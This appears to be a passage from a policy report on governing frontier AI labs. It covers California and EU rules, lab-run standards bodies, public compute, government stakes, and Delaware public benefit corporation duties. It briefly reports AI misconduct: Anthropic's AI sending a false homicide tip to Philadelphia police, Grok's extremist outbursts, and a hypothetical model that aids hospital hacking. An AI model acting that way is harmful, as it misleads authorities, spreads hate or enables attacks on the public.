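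*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training and development, with standards that the state sets. Under California's proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. No law now in force in California or New York restricts what a company does with its own machines for its own purposes, as such a cap would.

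*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. It also mentions a related idea, a limit on the percentage of compute that a lab may use for research and development. A limit of one half would already affect Anthropic, which spent most of its compute bill on research and development in the first half of 2026. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, using the same logs and bills they would use to check the promise about individuals. But labs would have an incentive to relabel research as customer service, for instance by selling compute to a friendly company that does experiments for them.

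Anthropic's experience with the Commerce Department in June suggests that these powers would need strict limits of their own. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge would make these powers harder to abuse. Newsom has also signed two laws that would supply inspectors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

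Independence will be hard to find. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it and co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers like banks, is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their work, but a regulator would recruit from the same small group.

The federal government has no comparable law. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump has endorsed a voluntary system. But after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". A lab that refused might face little legal risk, but it would remember how the administration treated Anthropic in February. Two bills could give federal policy a firmer legal basis. The revised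 FRONTIER Act would set a minimum national standard and add self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks. The newer SAFE AI Act was announced only in November.

EU law comes closest to addressing Amodei's warning about brainwashing. The AI Act bans systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The code of practice for the largest models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks to assess. The European Commission can fine a developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can have the model withdrawn from the market. It has begun to use this authority, questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Act mostly applies when a company puts something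 on the European market, so it largely doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research in the United States.

### Rules the labs write for themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also setting up their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

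The labs modelled their proposed body on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. The AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, so as things stand, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has said what enforcement powers the body would have.

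The body could still be useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding later. Common standards for incident reports would save a future regulator a lot of work, and customers and insurers might refuse to deal with a lab that the body had criticised. But its planned subjects all concern dangerous models, and three companies writing rules for themselves are unlikely to begin by limiting their own political influence.

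At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more ambitious plan to set a series of agreed ceilings on how far AI may surpass human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going above each ceiling. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as a person choosing among ten equally likely words, and better models have lower perplexity. Labs can measure it during training, so the ceilings could also cover models they keep for themselves.

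Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Two models could predict text equally well, but only the one with more practice might be able to complete a week's worth of programming. A lab just below the ceiling would therefore spend its money on reinforcement learning. It could also train on less of the kind of text used in the test, which would worsen the model's score without making it much less useful.

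Kaplan is probably right about the measure, although a ceiling based on a better one might work. Even a perfect ceiling would let the owner run ten million copies of a permitted model for any purpose. Enforcement would also depend on the labs. Evaluators with employee-level access could take the measurements and publish the results, but they could not halt a training run, and the labs might first need an exemption from competition law.

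### International pledges

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France could put the promises into its own law or press the EU to adopt them, but the Call creates no body to decide whether a signatory has broken it.

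Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten commitments that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted the principles but has no power over anyone who ignores them, and the King has very little power to enforce them.

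Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could go further because governments would make the promises. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on November 30 and intends to pursue it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He wants members to agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and use of the technology for public benefit. Those checks could cover compute logs and political slant if negotiators chose to include them.

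The G20 cannot fine a company or close a datacenter, so each member would have to enforce the compact through its own law. The United States matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there, but its government currently prefers that the industry regulate itself. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but no dedicated AI law. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles first, then a British bill.

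## Would public ownership or state control be safer?

Conduct rules leave the labs and their machines privately owned. Some people want to move part of the industry into public hands instead. They have proposed at least four ways to do this, which would give power to quite different people.

| Plan | Who would decide | Who would pay | Which power it would mainly reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute for researchers and small firms | Officials who choose among applicants | Taxpayers, often with private partners | Cloud companies' market power over small customers |
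| A publicly run AI model | A public agency or university | Taxpayers | Labs' power over users |
| Public shares in the labs | Whoever votes the shares, if they carry votes | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the government buys | Owners' wealth and, with enough votes, their control |
| State direction of the most advanced development | National leaders | Taxpayers and the companies involved | Labs' state-like power, which would pass to the state |

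### Public compute

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free computing time. A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build it. The pilot that began in January 2024 had far less money and relied partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

California's SB 53, which requires labs to publish safety plans, also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The law doesn't specify the cluster's budget or size, and the consortium could start only after the legislature funded it.

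Europe has the largest plans. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November that Europe intends to build seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The Commission wants each to have about 100,000 advanced chips and expects private partners to provide most of the money.

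The last column below compares each scheme with the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

| Scheme | Budget | Capacity | Share of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | $2.6 billion requested for the full version | About 5,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | £225 million | 5,448 chips, each similar to an H100 | 0.5% |
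| CalCompute (California) | None in the law | None yet | 0% |
| Gigafactories (EU) | About €30 billion | About 700,000 chips planned | 59%, if each chip equals one H100 |

At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of NAIRR's six-year request in about 24 days. The gigafactories look much more competitive, especially because their chips will be better than H100s. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, all seven gigafactories would roughly match the compute OpenAI used in December 2025. But Europe still has to build them, many users would share them, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

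These schemes won't produce a rival to the leading labs any time soon, but they could help people check on those labs. A researcher can test a chatbot for political slant with very little hardware, and 5,000 H100s would let universities study the inner workings of large open-weight models without relying on a lab or a cloud company for help.

### Who gets the chips?

If 500 research groups apply for 5,000 public chips, officials could give ten chips to each group or 500 chips to each of ten projects. The applicants generally have no vote in choosing between the even split, which would train more students, and the larger grants, which would allow serious work on big models.

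Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI should be governed as a commons. He builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities had run fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries under rules made by their users. Compute resembles irrigation water in one important way, since each hour on a chip or bucket of water can go to only one user.

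Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually let the people who live under the rules help change them. Garrido-Merchán finds that NAIRR and EuroHPC, the body behind Europe's public supercomputers, both fall short of that standard. NAIRR has an advisory structure, but administrators decide who is eligible and how much each user gets. He based this on the schemes' published designs, so we can't tell from it whether users are unhappy with their allocations.

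He suggests an elected allocation board or a council of the institutions that use the machines. Either would make it harder for a government to cut off researchers who had embarrassed it. But big universities could outvote startups, and a board that wanted to please everybody might give each applicant too few chips to do anything useful.

Garrido-Merchán also warns that sharing only one resource achieves little. If a company trains a model on public chips and keeps it private, the public has paid for the compute and gained no power. A public scheme could require users to publish the models they train, but then rich companies could use those models without contributing anything. The usual penalty for abusing such a shared resource is exclusion, which has little effect on a company that already has the model.

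### A publicly run model

A government could also offer the public its own chatbot. Public institutions have already trained models. In 2022 an international group of researchers released BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Both models were well behind the best commercial models of their time.

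A public service no longer needs to train its own model, because it could run an open-weight model only a few months behind the leaders. If running costs were $60 per user per year, the invented figure used earlier, serving 10 million users would cost $600 million a year, which most rich countries could afford. The service would give people an alternative to private labs for questions about their health or their vote, and it wouldn't need advertising.

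But a minister could slant a public chatbot as easily as xAI's staff changed Grok's prompt, and would have an obvious reason to before an election. The government would also hold users' conversations. An independent board and published prompts would reduce the risk of slanting. To protect privacy, the service could delete chats quickly or let people run the model on their own computers. If people could still choose commercial models, a slanted public one would do limited damage.

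### A government stake in the labs

In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pressing the idea on the administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that he was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

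There was still no deal in the autumn. Asked in an interview about taking shares in the labs, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He ruled out nationalising them. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting any shares into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children.

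The government has already invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office, according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that it often took the shares in exchange for federal money that originally came with no such condition. A larger stake doesn't necessarily bring more power. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but promised to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a share of the profits and very little control. At US Steel, it took a single special share that lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

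A 5% stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth about $150 to each American. It would barely restrain the lab and might protect it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that Altman may be trying to make friends in government. Neither has proof of a motive, but a government that owns shares in a lab does lose money when it regulates the lab strictly.

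Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes far further. It would make AI companies with over $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the bill covers datacenters, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models, so it would reach the labs' suppliers too. Large companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares and try to block decisions that hurt the public.

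This would greatly reduce the power of the labs' current owners. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. But shareholders vote on directors and mergers, not on system prompts or what an unreleased model does, so the commission would still depend on the directors to control each lab from day to day.

The commission's independence from the president is also doubtful. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific failings such as neglect of duty. A president who could dismiss members of this commission in the same way might gain a veto over half a dozen labs and most of their suppliers.

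*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But large technology companies pay out much less than 5% of their value each year, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to pay the dividend, its stake in each company would fall from half to about a quarter in 14 years, reducing its votes accordingly. Voters would also learn that a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost each of them about $100 a year.

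Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Norway's fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company, so that it doesn't end up running businesses. That makes it a good precedent for sharing wealth but not for controlling labs.

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in June, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that companies would move abroad.

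### One allied project

State direction would go further than share ownership, because governments would decide what the leading developers build. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of an American-led aircraft built by private contractors. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

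The partners would begin with one cluster and one large training run, then build bigger ones if it went well. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, or perhaps exclusively. Private labs could join, train smaller models or build on the project's models. Belfield says this would not ban private development, but a lab that couldn't buy the best chips would soon fall behind.

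He ranked his plan against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These claims are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements. The case for better security is the easiest to accept, because a government can demand background checks and sealed rooms that a company's staff would probably refuse. The case for safety depends on the project having a clear lead, which would give it time to test its models properly. Belfield expected the allies' control of chip manufacturing to provide that lead, but Chinese developers are so close behind that the project might be as rushed as the labs are.

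His argument about cost has also weakened. He thought a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be too expensive for any company. Anthropic alone has since committed about $900 billion to compute, though spread over nearly twenty years and many sites.

The plan's main drawback, which Belfield concedes, is that it would reduce the number of leading projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He replies that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the project. But a market with four leaders and several close followers is very different from one where a newcomer can't buy the chips.

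His claim that the plan would be hard to misuse depends on several governments being involved. Yet he expects the US government to make the final decisions, after consulting its allies or merely notifying them. The allies could withdraw in protest, but the computers would be in the US, under American guard. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have the most influence, because the next cluster would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Britain or Canada could do much less about a decision it disliked.

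### A lab with police

A government that ran a leading lab would have the lab's powers as well as its own. OpenAI might be able to work out from its chat records who was planning to join a protest, but it could not arrest those people. If the state ran ChatGPT, the same government would control both the records and the police.

State ownership would also remove an independent company's chance to refuse government demands. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company. If the government had owned every leading lab, only officials whom the president could dismiss would have been able to refuse. A government can also prosecute private labs more easily than its own secret programmes. Belfield, who favours a large role for the state, still ranked a purely national project as easier to misuse than a private one.

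Private owners can challenge a government seizure in court. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the government to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in less than two months. A lab that already belonged to the state would have no outside owner to bring such a case. Supporters of state control can answer that a government could seize the labs in an emergency anyway, so it is better to write the rules beforehand. That is a fair argument for planning, but it doesn't replace an owner's ability to sue.

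R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state ownership more generally and notes that people have called for political control of every major new technology. This doesn't prove much, because although some of those calls were mistaken, few people now think private companies should have been free to sell nuclear weapons.

### Elections, courts and public records

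ChatGPT's users cannot remove Altman the way voters can remove a president. A democratic government also has to obey a constitution, answer to courts and release many of its records. These are serious advantages over a private company and the main reason to trust a democracy with AI more than a dictatorship.

Elections work slowly, however. If AI made research ten times as fast, one presidential term would contain forty years of progress at the old pace. Voters also need to know what a government has done before they can punish it. During the Second World War, the US government hid the money for the atomic bomb from the vice president and nearly all of Congress. A state AI project with military uses would have similar reasons for secrecy.

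Democratic checks eventually corrected the US government's abuse of phone records, but the correction took nine years and depended on a leak. From 2006, a secret court repeatedly approved orders that let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' calls in bulk. In early 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. A few months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents that revealed the phone programme, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. In 2015, an appeals court found the programme unlawful and Congress ended it.

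A private lab can be more open than a state-run one in some respects. Securities law made Anthropic publish its compute contracts before it sold shares to the public, whereas the US government publishes little more than the totals of its intelligence budgets. Staff at a private lab can usually resign and talk to a journalist without going to prison, though they may lose money. As the report on AI-enabled coups warned, replacing staff with AI would weaken this protection at both kinds of lab.

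This objection is much stronger against a single state project than against public compute or a public chatbot, which add an institution without closing the existing ones. Even a government stake in the labs need not be very dangerous if the shares carry no votes. A joint project by allied countries would be safer if private labs could still buy chips and the agency running it had no authority over police or soldiers.

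Belfield's call for congressional oversight would need more detail, because secret briefings can leave legislators almost powerless. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret surveillance programme that worried him, but the rules barred him from consulting his staff or outside experts. He handwrote a letter of concern to Vice President Dick Cheney and kept a sealed copy. The public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later. Legislators who oversee a state AI project would need their own technical staff, access to the compute logs, and a legal way to warn the rest of Congress.

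## What does public benefit status require of a lab?

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so they are already supposed to serve more than their shareholders. If that duty were strict and somebody could enforce it, there would be less need for outsiders to control the labs. Both are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines how strict the duty is.

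### The duty in Delaware law

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. The law doesn't assign weights to these interests, so a board that put profit first nearly every time would probably comply if it honestly considered the other two.

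The company chooses its own public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people, communities or interests other than its stockholders. Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is much harder to tell whether a new model has made humanity better off in the long term than whether a company has kept a promise to plant a tree for every sale.

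A PBC must send its stockholders a report, at least every two years, on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The report must contain objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts and an assessment, but the board chooses the objectives and standards. A lab could measure itself by the number of safety papers it publishes, meet its target every year, and never mention its political donations. The company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its own rules require it to.

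A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware's original law made it difficult to become a PBC or stop being one. For example, it let some stockholders who opposed a conversion demand cash for their shares. According to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), Delaware made it easier in 2020 for listed companies to become PBCs. The same changes removed the two-thirds vote required to give up the status. A company now gives it up by amending its certificate, which normally requires a board proposal and a majority of the voting shares. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the other shareholders could not approve this alone.

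### Other kinds of company

A PBC is easy to confuse with a certified B Corp, a company that has earned a private label. *Bcorps B Boomin*, by the newsletter writer aspadari, compares the label to a Fair Trade mark for a whole company. A company can be a PBC, a B Corp or both.

| Type | Whom must the directors serve? | Who can sue if they neglect the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet | The company and its shareholders | Nobody, since the law gives it no public mission |
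| Delaware PBC, such as Anthropic | Shareholders, the people it affects and its stated benefit | Shareholders with enough stock |
| Nonprofit corporation, such as the OpenAI Foundation | Its charitable purpose | Usually only its directors and the state attorney general |
| Certified B Corp | Depends on its legal form | Depends on its legal form, though the certifier can withdraw the label |

The nonprofit has the strictest duty because it has no shareholders to balance against its purpose. Delaware also bars nonprofits from merging with PBCs, which rules out one way of turning a charity into a business.

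The difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation is smaller than it looks. American courts generally refuse to second-guess business decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. Alphabet's board could delay a Gemini model for safety reasons and justify the delay by saying that an accident would hurt the company's reputation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that scholars consider the PBC nearly redundant for this reason. But an ordinary board needs some argument that its caution will eventually help shareholders, while a PBC's board can openly accept a loss for the public's sake.

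Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and Google DeepMind still describes its mission as building AI to benefit humanity. Neither statement gives Alphabet's directors a legal duty to the public.

### A board delays a model

Suppose an AI lab is a Delaware PBC worth $1 trillion and has a new model ready in March. Its testers find that the model sometimes helps beginners break into hospital computer systems. The engineers need six months to fix this, and the finance department estimates that waiting would cost $5 billion in profit. The directors read the reports from the testers and the finance department, question the staff who wrote them, and vote to wait.

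A shareholder who sued over the lost $5 billion would almost certainly lose. Under section 365, the directors have met their duty to shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". These directors knew the risk and the cost, and none had a private reason to delay. Many sensible people would give up half a percent of a company's value to keep hospitals running.

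Suppose instead that the same directors read the same reports and vote to release the model in March, with extra monitoring. They reason that a rival will sell something similar by June, and that $5 billion would pay for a lot of safety research. This decision would probably survive a lawsuit too, because the directors were just as well informed and section 365 does not treat owning the company's shares as a conflict in itself. A court would not ask which of the two decisions was better for the public.

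The directors could lose in court if they released the model without looking at the test results, or if one of them secretly owned a business that needed it in March. Even then, they might not have to pay damages, because Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying for careless decisions. If there was no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests normally counts as no worse than carelessness.

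If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital, a patient who is hurt cannot sue under the PBC law. Under section 365, directors do not owe a person a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct, and under section 367, only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. The patient might be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product, but that would also be true if the lab were an ordinary corporation. Buying shares afterwards wouldn't help, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision.

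People who live near a datacenter or get slanted answers about an election are in the same position as the patient. The company must consider their interests, but they cannot force it to.

### Twenty billion dollars, or two million

Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. For a lab worth $1 trillion, that is $20 billion of stock. Only founders, large funds and major business partners are likely to own that much, and few of them would sue for a change that would lower the lab's profits.

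Stockholders can sue more easily once a company is listed, because they then need to own only 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. This rule has applied to Anthropic since it joined the Nasdaq in November, in a share sale that *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes as a record. The company began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Two percent of that is $30 billion, which is 15,000 times the $2 million threshold. At the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. Two hundred people with $10,000 worth each could meet the threshold by suing together.

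A pension fund or a well-organised campaign could meet that threshold. It is still stricter than the rule for ordinary corporations, since Delaware sets no minimum holding for suits on their behalf, according to a casebook on the legal publishing platform H2O. The threshold is presumably meant to protect directors from people who buy one share to harass them.

Stockholders who meet the threshold can sue, but they must still show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wildly unreasonable. There have been very few public cases like this, so nobody knows how a judge would treat one about a dangerous AI model. At a listed lab, this test, which is lenient to directors, is a much bigger obstacle for stockholders than the price of the shares they need to sue.

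### Three labs compared

A weak law could still affect behaviour if directors took their duty seriously. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) tested this by comparing the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a company with capped profits, and later turned that company into a PBC. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust that elects most of its directors. Lévesque could therefore compare the labs with each other and OpenAI with itself over time.

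Lévesque found that the labs differ in structure but behave alike. They all need huge amounts of money, and in her view they all put profit ahead of mission when the two conflict. She expects stock market listings to add to the pressure to favour profit, although listings also give activists new tools, including shareholder campaigns and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the legal form, because it covers only three labs, which differ in many other ways. Anthropic might have behaved worse as an ordinary corporation. Lévesque's claim about profit also seems too strong, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at a cost it estimated at up to several billion dollars, and it kept Mythos off the open market.

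But ordinary corporations sometimes show restraint too. In 2018, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its staff protested. In 2025, it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic dropped a major promise a year later. On this evidence, legal form has mattered less than who runs the company, what its staff will tolerate and how close the competition is.

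The Basis Point Insight opinion piece *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* goes further, calling the labs' use of PBC status "ethics-washing". It argues that a structure meant to protect humanity cannot be working if companies using it conduct mass surveillance and exploit workers. Those charges, if true, show that the status does little to prevent harm, but they don't prove that the founders adopted it insincerely.

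### Amoral drift

The Harvard chapter explains why good intentions might fade. It starts with "amoral drift", the term economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used to describe how listed companies gradually abandon their social aims.

Suppose a company avoids polluting a river, and its shares are worth $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $120. A woman with 1,000 shares would gladly give up $20,000 to keep the river clean, but there are a billion shares and her decision won't affect the outcome. If she refuses, the river probably gets polluted anyway and she has less money. So she sells, and so do the others. The directors can foresee this, and may start polluting first to keep the share price up and the bidder away.

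The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving shareholders less power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, and suppliers such as Microsoft hold stakes in the labs. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want a higher share price as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

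In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft promised them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left. The employees had a lot at stake, since some outside investors were considering writing their own OpenAI shares down to nothing. Employees sold shares the following February at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had once said that its work would practically stop if Microsoft cut them off.

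The chapter concludes that PBC status would probably not have prevented this. That seems right, because a legal duty to balance interests can't make engineers stay. But the chapter describes its account of the staff's motives as speculative. Some employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that had barely explained itself.

One of its suggested remedies is to pay staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But such shares usually vest after about three years, and some harms might take decades to appear. Somebody also has to judge whether the lab has met its goals, and a board that has already drifted from its mission would probably judge leniently.

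The chapter was about private companies, but Anthropic's listing also exposes it to the older kind of drift, since employees and investors can now watch the share price every day. A bidder could not easily take over the company while the founders hold a majority of the general votes. But the directors may still pay attention to a falling share price, which makes hiring and raising money harder.

### Musk's lab gives up the status

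xAI, Elon Musk's lab, registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. Nevada's law was stricter than Delaware's in one useful respect. As The Decoder explained at the time, it required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and to publish a report.

xAI gave up its public benefit status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the change became widely known only the following year, when CNBC found it in state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission.

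There is no reason to think public benefit status would have prevented Grok's outbursts about "white genocide" and "MechaHitler", which came a year after xAI dropped it. An annual report might have described them months later. But xAI's change does show that a controlling owner can end the obligation whenever it becomes inconvenient, without announcing it. A listed company like Anthropic would at least have to hold its vote on such a change in public.

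### Anthropic stops promising to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the measures for that level were ready. It did not make this commitment conditional on what other labs were doing.

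Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews, and makes separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one lab paused while less careful labs carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

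The argument has some merit, because a lab with a short lead would lose it by pausing, and somebody else would build much the same dangerous model. But a pause by a leading lab would also be dramatic evidence of danger, and might persuade a government to stop the others. Anthropic could also have expected in 2023 that it would have competitors. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred the new policy's flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the purpose of a binding commitment is to hold when the lab later wants to change course.

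In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. Mowshowitz later read the company's prospectus and thought it played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

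PBC status did nothing to stop the change. The commitment was in a company policy that Anthropic could rewrite, and a stockholder who sued over it would have had to show that no sensible person could accept the argument about careless rivals. The underlying problem is that if directors believe humanity is safer when their lab stays ahead, they can count almost any profitable decision as a public benefit, which leaves very little to balance against profit.

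Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei the three-day ultimatum the day the new policy took effect. Within a week, Anthropic had given up one expensive restraint and risked a large part of its business to keep another. Its legal duty was the same in both cases and would have allowed the opposite choice in each.

### When directors choose restraint

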